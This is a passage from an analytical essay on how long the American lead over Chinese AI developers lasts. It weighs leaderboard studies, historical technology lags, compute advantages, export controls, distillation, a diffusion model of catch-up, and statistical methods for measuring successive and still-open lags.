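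Three eras are weak evidence that leads halve from one era to the next, and the result depends on which model each measurement starts from. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a weak choice for the first era, because the much stronger GPT-4 came out within weeks of it. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, the last closed model of that era, after only about seven months, which is less than the 8.5 months of the reasoning era. If GPT-5.2 represents the agentic era instead of Opus 4.5, the leads are 17, 8.5 and six months, so the lead still shrinks each time but doesn't halve the second time.

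The study's description of a cycle is more convincing than its trend. In this cycle, a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, other developers work out what it did, and the gap closes only until somebody finds the next method. The study's scores are also only a rough guide. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the study's measure, but SemiAnalysis staff say they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

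### A more crowded leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looks at the whole field, whereas the comparisons so far cover only a leader and its nearest follower. It averages Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, for 422 models from 59 organisations, across eight categories such as mathematics, coding and creative writing.

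Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top also grew to 2.4 times what it had been, so the gaps did not shrink only because the leading companies listed more models.

The study also asks whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For each new release it fits the equation

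$$\text{gain} = \beta \times \text{gap} + a + b + e$$

Here the gain is how much a developer improved in one category with a release, and the gap is how far it trailed the best rival before that release. The term *a* accounts for what is typical of that developer in that category, *b* accounts for what is typical of that category in that quarter, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of *β* is 0.48, so each additional 10 points of gap went with an additional 4.8 points of gain, on average. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

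Some of this could be chance, because a model whose rating is low through bad luck will tend to have a better-rated successor. Raman and colleagues checked for that and concluded that noise alone does not explain the result. Still, a positive *β* does not mean that followers catch up. The term *b* removes the progress that everyone makes in a quarter, so a developer could improve fastest in its weakest categories and still trail in all of them for years.

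The shrinking gaps also need careful interpretation. As a leaderboard adds models, the tenth and fiftieth places go to better ones even if nobody gains on the leader, just as the fiftieth-fastest runner in a city is faster than the fiftieth-fastest in a village. Arena's voters also find strong models hard to tell apart on everyday requests. The study gives good evidence that more models are now close behind the leader, but not that the leader's advantage lasts less time than before.

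Raman and colleagues also prove that gaps must vanish in the long run if followers keep directing their improvements at the areas where they trail and everyone's progress slows towards zero as investment accumulates. The *β* estimate lends some support to the first condition. There is no sign yet of the slowdown, since Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and the proof has little bearing on AI until progress starts to slow.

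A company can keep a speciality for years without ever leading overall. After allowing for each developer's overall strength, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall rating would suggest.

### Weapons, rockets and chips

Rivalries over earlier technologies offer longer records. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), tabulated when different countries acquired nuclear weapons, satellites and other strategically important technologies. The dates of the best-known cases, and of one from the chip industry, give these lags:

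| Capability | First | Next | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 |
| Chips with FinFET transistors | Intel, April 2012 | Samsung, April 2015 | 36 |

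The definition of a match matters as much here as it does in AI. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. If that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the lag was nine months rather than three years. Alan Shepard reached space in May 1961, less than a month after Yuri Gagarin, but he did not go into orbit.

The American nuclear monopoly is the case cited most often, and it resembles AI in two ways. The follower was a state with a powerful motive to catch up, and it had help from the leader's work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on secrets from the American project, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Outsiders also overestimated how much time was left. On 1 July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one less than two months later. The insiders who thought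 in early 2024 that China was years behind made the same kind of error.

The comparison is poor in other respects. A country either has a working bomb or does not, so the Soviet Union could end the monopoly with one test. By the time an AI developer matches today's best model, the leader will have a better one. The United States also kept its bombs to itself, whereas AI companies sell access to their best models to almost anyone, including customers who want to build a competitor. Both differences suggest that a single AI capability should stay exclusive for less time than the bomb did, though the second difference may not last if developers begin to withhold their strongest models.

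The space race is a better guide to the very short lags. The United States was able to launch a satellite within four months of Sputnik because its engineers had already been working on rockets and satellites for years. DeepSeek may likewise have been well into its work on reasoning models when OpenAI released o1-preview. If so, the four months to R1 are a poor measure of how fast a developer can copy an idea that is new to it.

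Intel's lead in chip manufacturing most closely resembles a lead in AI. Intel made successive generations of one product, in factories that cost more each time, against well-funded rivals. In 2007 it began selling processors with a new insulating material in their transistors, and competitors needed about three years to follow. In 2012 it was first to sell FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel shaped like a fin, and competitors again needed three years. By then the lead had survived a change of technology and looked very secure.

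Intel lost its lead in chip manufacturing within the decade. It had planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but did not ship it in volume until 2019. Its rival TSMC had started volume production of a comparable process in 2018. TSMC was improving steadily, but Intel lost its lead mainly because its own next process was delayed, which measuring its rivals' progress would not have revealed.

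Intel introduced a new chip manufacturing process about every two years, so its three-year lead was roughly one and a half generations. If a generation in AI is eight ECI points, or about seven months, China's lag of six or seven months is about one generation. Measured in generations, the American lead in AI is not so different from the one that Intel lost. An important difference is that an AI developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, whereas nobody can learn how to run a chip factory by buying the chips.

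Progress in electronic components is also less regular than progress on the ECI. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked the best available values of 29 properties, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million records from distributors' catalogues. They looked for bursts in which the best value improved by more than about a quarter in a year. Of these bursts, 78% ended after one year, and the first jump accounted for an average of 79% of the improvement over three years.

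The study does not measure how long any manufacturer stayed ahead, so it does not show whether such bursts produce lasting leads. Across 204 properties, M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether data on the range of products and on competition between manufacturers would help to forecast the next advance. Forecasts using these data were no better than those based on the past record of the frontier alone. If AI returned to bursts like those around o1, the state of the market might be an equally poor guide to who would make the next jump.

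### How long market leaders stay ahead

Economists disagree about how long leading firms in general stay ahead. *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007) contrasts two traditions. One follows the historian Alfred Chandler, who thought that leading firms tend to keep their position for a long time, and the other follows Joseph Schumpeter, who expected innovation to keep displacing them. Individual cases cannot settle the disagreement. Intel's history, for example, fits Chandler's view up to about 2015 and Schumpeter's after that.

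In *Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2002), Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli studied 6,772 American companies in 40 industries over 25 years and found that only about 5% had clearly outperformed their industry for at least ten years. Their measures were financial, so the result does not transfer directly to AI capability, because a company can lose money on the best model or earn well from the third-best.

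Their follow-up, *Schumpeter's Ghost* (2005), fits the AI record better. It found that superior performance had become harder to sustain in a wide range of industries, not only in high technology, and that firms that stayed ahead increasingly did so through a series of short advantages. The American lead in AI has looked similar so far. China has matched most of the leading American models within nine months, but every model that took the top place on the ECI up to mid-2026 was American.

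## What keeps a lead open, and what closes it?

American developers have far more computing power ("compute") than Chinese developers, which widens the American lead, but Chinese developers learn from American models, which narrows it. These two causes explain most of the lead's size. Forecasters need to know how much each contributes, because different events would end each effect.

### How many months is a compute advantage worth?

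The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many months compute adds to the American lead and how many distillation removes. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lead close to the lags that evaluators measure.

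According to 80,000 Hours, distillation on this scale is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times the chips. That detail suggests the formula. If every doubling of the compute advantage *R* adds the same number of months, then

$$\text{lead in months} = k \times \log_2 R$$

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so *k* is 13/4, or 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation's 6.5 months then equal two doublings, or a factor of four. The figures fit so neatly that IFP probably used a log-linear rule like this one, but the formula is inferred from its results, and the actual one may be more complicated. The rule is logarithmic because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute rather than a fixed extra amount.

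The value of *k* depends on how much of the frontier's progress comes from compute. If both sides' compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need 24 months to reach the leader's current level of compute. If compute were the only source of progress, the lag in capability would also be 24 months. IFP's figure of 13 months is consistent with compute supplying slightly more than half of progress, and better methods that reach both sides supplying the rest. With the same compute advantage, the lag would be eight months if compute supplied a third of progress, and 18 months if it supplied three-quarters.

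IFP gave different figures in a report of August 2026. There it put the compute advantage at ten times and the actual lead at about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. Fifteen months from a tenfold advantage is about 4.5 months per doubling instead of 3.25. The two sets of figures lead to very different answers about what an eighteen-month lead would take:

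| What distillation recovers | Advantage needed, at 3.25 months per doubling | Advantage needed, at 4.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 times | 16 times |
| As many months as now (6.5 or 7) | about 190 times | 46 times |
| The same share of the lead as now | about 2,200 times | about 180 times |

The bottom row matters because distillation might recover a fixed 6.5 months or half of the lead. These amounts are the same today but would differ if the lead were longer. If distillation always recovers half, an 18-month lead requires enough compute for a 36-month one. We can't tell which is right from IFP's figures because they cover only a single moment.

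The rule may also fail for very large advantages. In its August report, IFP says raising the advantage to well over 100 times would add "several months" to the lead. Under the log-linear rule, another factor of ten would add 11 to 15 months, so IFP may expect diminishing returns.

Estimates of the size of the advantage also differ. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at only five times and China's lag at three to six months. It points out that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. A national total is therefore the wrong figure for judging a lead between the best models. A government that gave most of its chips to one developer could shrink the lead without obtaining more chips.

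### Export controls and the ways around them

The compute advantage comes largely from policy. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes for the rest.

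IFP estimates that these controls have led America to produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China. America has access to only about ten times as much, because Chinese companies also use American chips. They buy some legally, smuggle some and rent many more in foreign data centres. They use rented chips to train even their best models. The White House has asserted, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

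If governments closed all these routes, the advantage in access would approach the advantage in production. An advantage of 50 to 100 times would be enough for an eighteen-month lead if copying stopped too. If copying continued at its present level, that advantage would still be enough on the August figures, but not on the others. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead requires little more than an end to distillation, but a 24-month lead would take an advantage of roughly 40 times on the August figures and 170 times on the others, even with no distillation.

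Governments can close at least some of the routes. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Ahmed reports that the Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting to Chinese companies, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. But governments can reverse such measures. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip that matters for training, though Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it.

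A good Chinese model is weak evidence that export controls have failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect an ecosystem more than individual training runs. A developer in a country short of chips may still gather enough for one large run, but the shortage limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve.

### Learning from the leader

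A follower needs less compute when the leader's advances spread to it. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, lists distillation and industrial espionage, along with foreign chips, as ways China tries to offset its compute shortage. Waiting also helps followers, because training data that frontier labs bought at a premium often sells for far less a few months later, according to ChinaTalk.

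Distillation has become more valuable because frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and trains on whatever works. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the finished answers from a leader's model skips most of the failed attempts. The article cites an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

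That experiment shows that distillation works, but it is weak evidence of how much distillation has helped Chinese flagships. A small model can gain a lot from a much stronger one, whereas Chinese flagships are only months behind the American models they learn from. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based its 6.5-month estimate on experiments like this one and had little other useful evidence. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. His estimate agrees with IFP's in proportion but implies fewer months.

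More is known about the scale of the copying than about its effect. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking harder for customers who collect outputs in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%. But it expects some copiers to find ways around them, and a developer can't hide the outputs that its customers need.

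A 99% fall in harvested data could reduce what Chinese developers learn by less than 99%, because they may have collected more than they needed and the data they can still get may be the most useful. ChinaTalk argues that they have copied most in agentic coding, where they can run tests to check what they collect, and that they are also closest to the American models there.

### A ceiling on the lag

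Gan offers a simple law for how such learning affects a lead. Each month, the follower gains an amount *a* from its own research plus a share *δ* of the capability gap *G*:

$$\text{follower's monthly progress} = a + \delta G$$

If the leader advances at a constant speed *v*, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − *δG* each month. While the gap is small, there is little to copy and a leader that is faster than *a* pulls away. As the gap grows, so does diffusion, until the follower is moving as fast as the leader. Setting the change to zero gives the gap at which this happens:

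$$G^* = \frac{v-a}{\delta}$$

Gan's result is in points of capability. Turning it into months takes one more step, which is derived here and is not Gan's. A leader with speed *v* needs *G\**/*v* months to cover the resting gap, so the steady lag is

$$L^* = \frac{G^*}{v} = \frac{1-a/v}{\delta}$$

Since *a* can't be negative, the top of the fraction is never more than one, so the steady lag is at most 1/*δ*. A follower that did no research and closed a tenth of the gap each month would settle ten months behind, however fast the leader moved. Any research of its own would bring it closer.

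In Gan's main scenario, the diffusion rate *δ* is 10.6% a month, which limits the steady lag to about nine months. For a steady lag of eighteen months, *δ* would have to be below about 5.6% a month. If the follower's own research ran at a fifth of the leader's speed, *δ* would have to be below 4.4% for the same lag.

The ceiling also limits how much a leader can increase the lag by going faster. If the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's and *δ* is 10.6%, the lag settles at 4.7 months. If the leader then doubles its speed, the gap in points triples, but the lag rises only to 7.1 months.

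This contradicts the log-linear rule, in which enough compute can produce a lead of any length. Under Gan's law, more compute makes the leader faster, which brings the lag closer to the ceiling but never past it. The log-linear rule's 190-fold figure assumes that copying recovers the same 6.5 months from a much bigger lead, whereas Gan assumes that a bigger gap gives the follower proportionally more to copy.

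IFP gives one reason to doubt Gan's assumption. A model much smaller than its American teacher learns less from it, so a follower that is very short of compute may be unable to use everything it can see. Diffusion would then level off as the gap grew, and the ceiling would disappear. Export controls and measures against distillation would also reinforce each other. Both accounts are probably partly right, with diffusion rising in proportion to the gap when it is small and more slowly when it is large. In that case the ceiling is a good guide to leads of a few months but not to leads of two years.

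### Why a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lag

Once the leader stops, the follower slows down because there is less and less left to copy. Gan shows that a follower starting *G*₀ points behind draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. A follower that never copied anything would catch up in exactly its lag. In Gan's main scenario diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, which is why it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The same dependence that keeps the follower close also gives the leader more time to pause.

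Two followers with the same lag can be very different threats. For example, two followers might each be about seven and a half months behind a steady leader. The first does research at a fifth of the leader's speed and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The second does research at three-fifths of the leader's speed and closes 5.3%. If the leader stops, the first needs about 15 months to catch up and the second needs fewer than ten.

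A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario the leader can slow down a lot, because at the same date and level of capability the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan calculates that the leader could cut the share of compute it uses for research from 50% to about 0.9% and never lose its lead. If the leader cuts that share to 0.5% and puts a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shrinks the gap, which leaves the leader less time if it later wants to stop.

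Some Chinese developers seem to share the view that copying alone won't put them ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. Another report said ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, so the ban may not reflect only Zhang's view of the technology.

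American restrictions on copying lower *δ*, but if other companies follow ByteDance, the restrictions may also raise *a* by giving Chinese developers a reason to invest in their own research. The lag could then stay the same while a pause became more dangerous.

### How far to trust the ceiling

No one has measured *δ*. Gan chose it to fit the lag and catch-up time he borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the nine-month ceiling isn't independent evidence for either figure. A longer lag would have given a higher ceiling.

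Gan also works out what share of the follower's progress must come from diffusion if the follower's lag is four or eight months and it still needs 12 months to catch up. For this purpose he holds its own research constant, whereas in the main scenario it accelerates. The last two columns follow from his formulas:

| Lag when the leader stops | Share of progress from diffusion | Share of the gap closed each month (*δ*) | Ceiling on the steady lag |
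|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 23.5% | 4 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 13.3% | 7.5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 7.3% | 14 months |

The ceiling is below eighteen months in every row, but it more than triples from the top row to the bottom. An extra month or two of lag, which is within current measurement error, changes the ceiling substantially. The figures therefore support the claim that an eighteen-month lead would need slower diffusion than these scenarios assume, but they don't support a precise limit.

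The historical record fits the law loosely. Only one of China's completed lags, the 14 months for GPT-4, is clearly above the ceiling in Gan's main scenario. The law can accommodate that exception because the ceiling applies only once the lag has settled, and in 2023 Chinese developers were still starting out. Diffusion may also have been slower then. But since the law is consistent with both the long lag and the short ones, the record is a fairly weak test of it.

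Several of its assumptions are doubtful. One is that both sides' own research proceeds at a steady pace, which AI systems that automate research could soon change. Another is that the follower can learn from the leader's progress immediately, although nobody can distil a model they have no access to. If the leader keeps each model private for some months and the follower can learn only from released ones, the true lag grows by the length of the delay, while the lag measured from release dates stays the same. ChinaTalk guesses that holding models back already adds about two months to the American lead, which would raise the nine-month ceiling to about 11 months. Spies and departing employees don't have to wait for a release, so the real effect is probably smaller.

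Theft fits the law worst of all. Steady diffusion closes a gap gradually, but a follower that stole the parameters of the leader's best model would close it immediately if it had the chips to run the model. This could happen even after a long record of slow diffusion.

### Does scarcity make followers efficient?

The argument that the chip shortage has helped China starts with DeepSeek, which claimed to have trained its breakthrough model for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions. Engineers who can't buy more chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one, and AI Under Heaven says Chinese labs lead the world in research that makes AI models more efficient. If scarcity keeps producing such advances, America's lead in AI capability will be less durable than the compute gap suggests.

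Anson Ho of Epoch AI replies that there is little reason to expect labs short of compute to find better methods faster than labs with plenty. Finding better methods requires experiments, which need chips. A shortage of chips may lead Chinese researchers to focus on efficiency without making them better at research overall.

A more efficient method helps a follower catch up only while the leader lacks it. Under the log-linear rule, a method that doubled what Chinese developers got from each chip would shorten the American lead by 3.25 months if they kept it to themselves. Once American labs adopted it, that gain would disappear. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their best models, which makes such a method hard to keep secret.

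Ideas also spread quickly between labs, which helps close a lead. Epoch AI describes how researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that a similar result is possible and worth their effort. This can happen even if the leader keeps its methods secret.

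Since ideas spread in both directions, secret tricks are unlikely to sustain a long lead for either side. Compute is a more plausible cause of a lead that recurs from one generation to the next, because two companies can use the same idea at once but not the same chip.

### Talent and money

China has plenty of AI talent but is short of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work. This helps explain how Chinese companies build good models with few chips. It also means that Chinese developers could probably use extra compute quickly, so a lead based on chips could shrink fast if China's supply improved.

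Money is a more serious constraint. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan said that limited capital, as well as export controls, restricts Chinese labs' access to compute, especially at startups.

The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites public reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the higher price accounts for roughly two months of lag and the lower spending for roughly 6.5. These effects may overlap, because companies may spend less when they can't buy the chips they want. Still, the comparison suggests that a large increase in Chinese investment might close the gap, but cheaper chips alone would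 not.

Revenue can help sustain the American lead because sales pay for the chips that train the next model. But selling a model also exposes it to copying. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue. A company under pressure from rivals could decide that this is too much to lose, particularly if those rivals serve the customers it turns away.

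### What to check before calling a lead durable

A forecaster should start by comparing the compute that the best-supplied developer on each side can use, including rented chips, and then estimate how that ratio will change over the follower's next few releases. Chip production is a misleading substitute because access to chips is far less unequal than production. Qian warns that people who think China is winning often mistake resources for useful capabilities, and people who think America's lead is safe can make the same mistake.

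The rate of diffusion is harder to observe, but the recent restrictions can help us estimate it. Suppose Chinese developers do research at a fifth of the American speed and have been closing 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion. The lag would be about seven and a half months. If restrictions halved diffusion, the lag would grow slowly toward 15 months, reaching between nine and ten after half a year and about 11 after a year. So a lag that has barely changed a few months after a crackdown is little evidence of whether the crackdown worked.

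If the lag is still seven months at the end of 2027, with the restrictions in force throughout, that would be much more informative, because it would suggest that Chinese research was stronger than IFP and Gan suppose or that copying had continued by other routes. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because Washington has restricted rented compute at about the same time as American companies have restricted distillation. If the lag reaches the nine months that Ahmed mentions, either a lack of chips or the limits on distillation could explain it.

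A lead's durability also depends on who can remove its cause. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) put China six to eight months behind the United States, and increasingly reliant on American technology to stay that close, in an interview in which CFR's Michael Froman discussed Kimi K3. That reliance gives Washington considerable influence over the lag, but it also makes the lead depend on export controls that a later administration or a chip company's lobbying could undo. A three-year forecast has to include the chance that the controls end sooner.

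Chip controls could also stay in place but stop mattering if China can make the chips it needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following closely while building a domestic chip industry, which Chinese planners expect to take about ten years. If they are right, a chip advantage could sustain a lead through many generations of models without being permanent. If they succeed in half the time, the measured lag between Chinese and American models may give little warning, because new factories take years to build and don't affect the models until their chips are in use.

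## Why measure the lag over several successive generations?

A long lag can result from causes that will also lengthen the next one, or from chance, and one measurement rarely shows which. Chinese models took 14 months to pass GPT-4 but only about four to pass o1-mini, which came out a year and a half after GPT-4. A forecast based only on GPT-4's lag would have predicted far longer leads than America has had since.

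A single lag can be long partly because of timing. It ends only when a follower releases a better model, so it includes the follower's wait between releases. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of OpenAI's o3 in December 2025. A slightly better score would have ended the lag behind o3 at seven and a half months, but it lasted almost two months longer, until the release of Kimi K2.5. The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro was either two or eight months behind the frontier, depending on which benchmarks were used. A long lag may also come from a breakthrough that the leader won't repeat.

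Measuring the lag over several generations averages out bad timing, because a follower that narrowly missed one model is no more likely than usual to narrowly miss the next. It also tests whether the leader can renew its lead after the follower has responded, which a single measurement can't do, however precise it is.

### How a breakthrough fades

Gan's law of diffusion predicts what happens after a breakthrough. If the gap is *G*₀ today and the leader advances at a constant speed, the gap after *t* months is

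$$G(t) = G^* + (G_0 - G^*)\,e^{-\delta t}$$

where *G\** is again the resting gap and *δ* the monthly rate of diffusion. A one-off jump by the leader raises *G*₀ but leaves *G\** unchanged, so the extra advantage fades. If *δ* is 10.6%, as in Gan's main scenario, half of it is gone after six and a half months.

Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and the follower is usually eight points behind, a lag of about seven months. The leader then gains an extra eight points from a one-time breakthrough. Under Gan's law, the follower needs 9.4 months to match the breakthrough model. A model that the leader releases seven months later stays ahead for 8.2 months, and its successor, after another seven months, for 7.6. If the leader had instead found a way to reduce diffusion permanently, its lags would have grown from model to model. A first lag of nine months is consistent with either explanation,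 so the later lags are needed to tell them apart.

Some evidence suggests that followers respond this way. If they closed 48% of an unusual gap with every release, as the estimate by Raman and colleagues suggests, 27% would remain after two releases and 14% after three. But the relationship was strongest among models that were weak to begin with, so a close rival may respond less. The estimate also describes gaps in single Arena categories, which a developer could close by shifting effort from one category to another.

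### How much three readings are worth

Call each measured lag a reading. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much further readings can add. Suppose that before any measurement a lead has a 10% chance of being durable. Suppose also that a reading comes out above the threshold for 80% of durable leads and 20% of transient ones. These numbers are only illustrative. Each reading above the threshold then multiplies the odds of durability by 0.8/0.2, or four, so after *n* such readings the odds are

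$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4^{\,n}$$

| Readings above the threshold | Probability that the lead is durable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |

A lead that passes one reading is still more likely to be transient than durable, because transient leads are much more common. Of 100 leads, 10 are durable and 90 are transient. Eight of the durable ones pass the first reading, but so do 18 of the transient ones. After three readings, about five durable leads and fewer than one transient lead remain.

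The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Three successes would raise a 1% probability that the lead is durable to only 39%, but they would raise a 30% probability to 96%. A reading below the threshold divides the odds by four, so if the starting probability is 10%, two successes and one failure bring it to 31%, the same as one success alone.

Requiring three successes out of three would also reject many durable leads. In this example, only 51% of them would pass. If two successes out of three were enough, 90% would pass, but so would 10% of transient leads, and a lead that passed would have only a 49% chance of being durable. Medical screening involves the same choice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes methods for choosing how many times to test a patient, and how many positive results to require, so that false positives and false negatives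 both stay within set limits.

The higher the threshold for passing a reading, the fewer generations we need to measure. If only 5% of transient leads could pass, each pass would multiply the odds that the lead is durable by 16, as much as two passes in the table.

### Why three readings may count as one

Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if the readings are independent once we know whether the lead is durable. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, give the example of a dog that barks mostly when its owner, Carol, is out. Carol is more often at home in the evening, so the dog barks less then. But if you already know whether Carol is home, the time of day doesn't help you predict whether the dog is barking. The time and the barking are therefore separate pieces of evidence about where she is.

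Successive lags may not be separate in this sense. To simulate tests that depend on each other, Salinas and Stanford sometimes replace a test's own random draw with one that it shares with the other tests. Applying their method to the example above gives these results:

| Chance that a reading uses the shared draw | Probability of durability after three successes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
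| 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 31% |

If all three readings have the same cause, the second and third add nothing. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests are positively dependent, an infected patient who has tested positive once is more likely to test positive again, so the second result is less informative.

Lags in AI can share a cause in several ways. One is that a single release by a follower can end more than one lag. Only five Chinese models ended the eight lags from o1-mini's to GPT-5.2 Pro's. Kimi K3, for example, passed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day. If Moonshot had released it two months later, that one delay could have made both lags two months longer. The eight lags are therefore closer to five independent measurements than to eight.

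An error in the index can also affect every reading. If Chinese models' ECI scores are too high because their developers optimise harder for public tests, every lag measured on the index will be too short. Measuring a later generation on the same index repeats the error, so using another organisation's tests, such as CAISI's, for some of the readings would do more to expose it.

A single breakthrough can also lengthen several lags, especially where diffusion is slow. Under Gan's law, a steady lag of eighteen months requires *δ* to be below about 5.6%, and at that rate half of a one-off jump remains after a year. Three models released six months apart could therefore all benefit from the same invention. The slow diffusion that makes an eighteen-month lag possible also makes successive readings less independent.

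Long lags in successive generations can share a cause that is real but temporary. For example, three long lags during one period of strict export controls would be good evidence that the lead will last as long as the controls do, but weak evidence that it would survive their repeal.

### Lags that are still running

Nobody knows the final length of a lag that is still open. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The usual examples are medical, such as a patient who is still alive when a study ends, but *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes that researchers in other fields use the same methods.

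Leaving out open lags makes leads look too short, because long lags are the most likely to be still open. Treating open lags as if they had ended today also makes leads look too short, because it cuts each one off before its true end. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 cases with a true median of 25. When they dropped the censored (still open) cases, the estimate was 22.06.

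The American record shows the same bias. At the end of 2025, three of the eight lags from o1-mini's through GPT-5.2 Pro's had ended, after 4.0, 4.3 and 7.3 months. The other five had been running for three weeks to eight and a half months. Dropping the unfinished lags gives a median of 4.3 months, and treating them as complete gives 4.2.

The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Each time a lag ends, one counts how many lags had been under observation for at least that long, including those still open, and calculates what share of them continued. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion of all lags that last beyond each point:

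| Length at which a lag ended | Lags observed for at least that long | Proportion lasting longer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 months | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4.3 months | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 7.3 months | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The estimated median is 7.3 months, the point where the proportion first falls below half. The five open lags have since ended, and the median of all eight is about seven months. With so few lags, some of the estimate's accuracy is luck, but the method also did well in the large simulation by Alligon and colleagues, where it gave 25.09.

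In this calculation, an American model that had gone unmatched for 18 months would count as a lag of at least 18 months. It would provide evidence only about those 18 months, not about any later month.

The opposite error comes from studying leads because they have lasted. Alligon and colleagues describe a study that found Oscar winners lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that accounted for this found no significant difference. Similarly, leads that end within weeks rarely attract much analysis, so a collection of famous leads will make leads look more durable than they are. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which models to include, such as every model that takes first place on the ECI.

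A follower may also stop building frontier models, and then it can no longer match the leader. Recording its lag as if it could still catch up would exaggerate the chance of catching up. The same mistake in data on bone marrow and stem cell transplants, treating patients who had died as if they could still relapse, put the five-year risk of relapse at 51.5% when it was really 31.6%.

### Does a lead's age predict its future?

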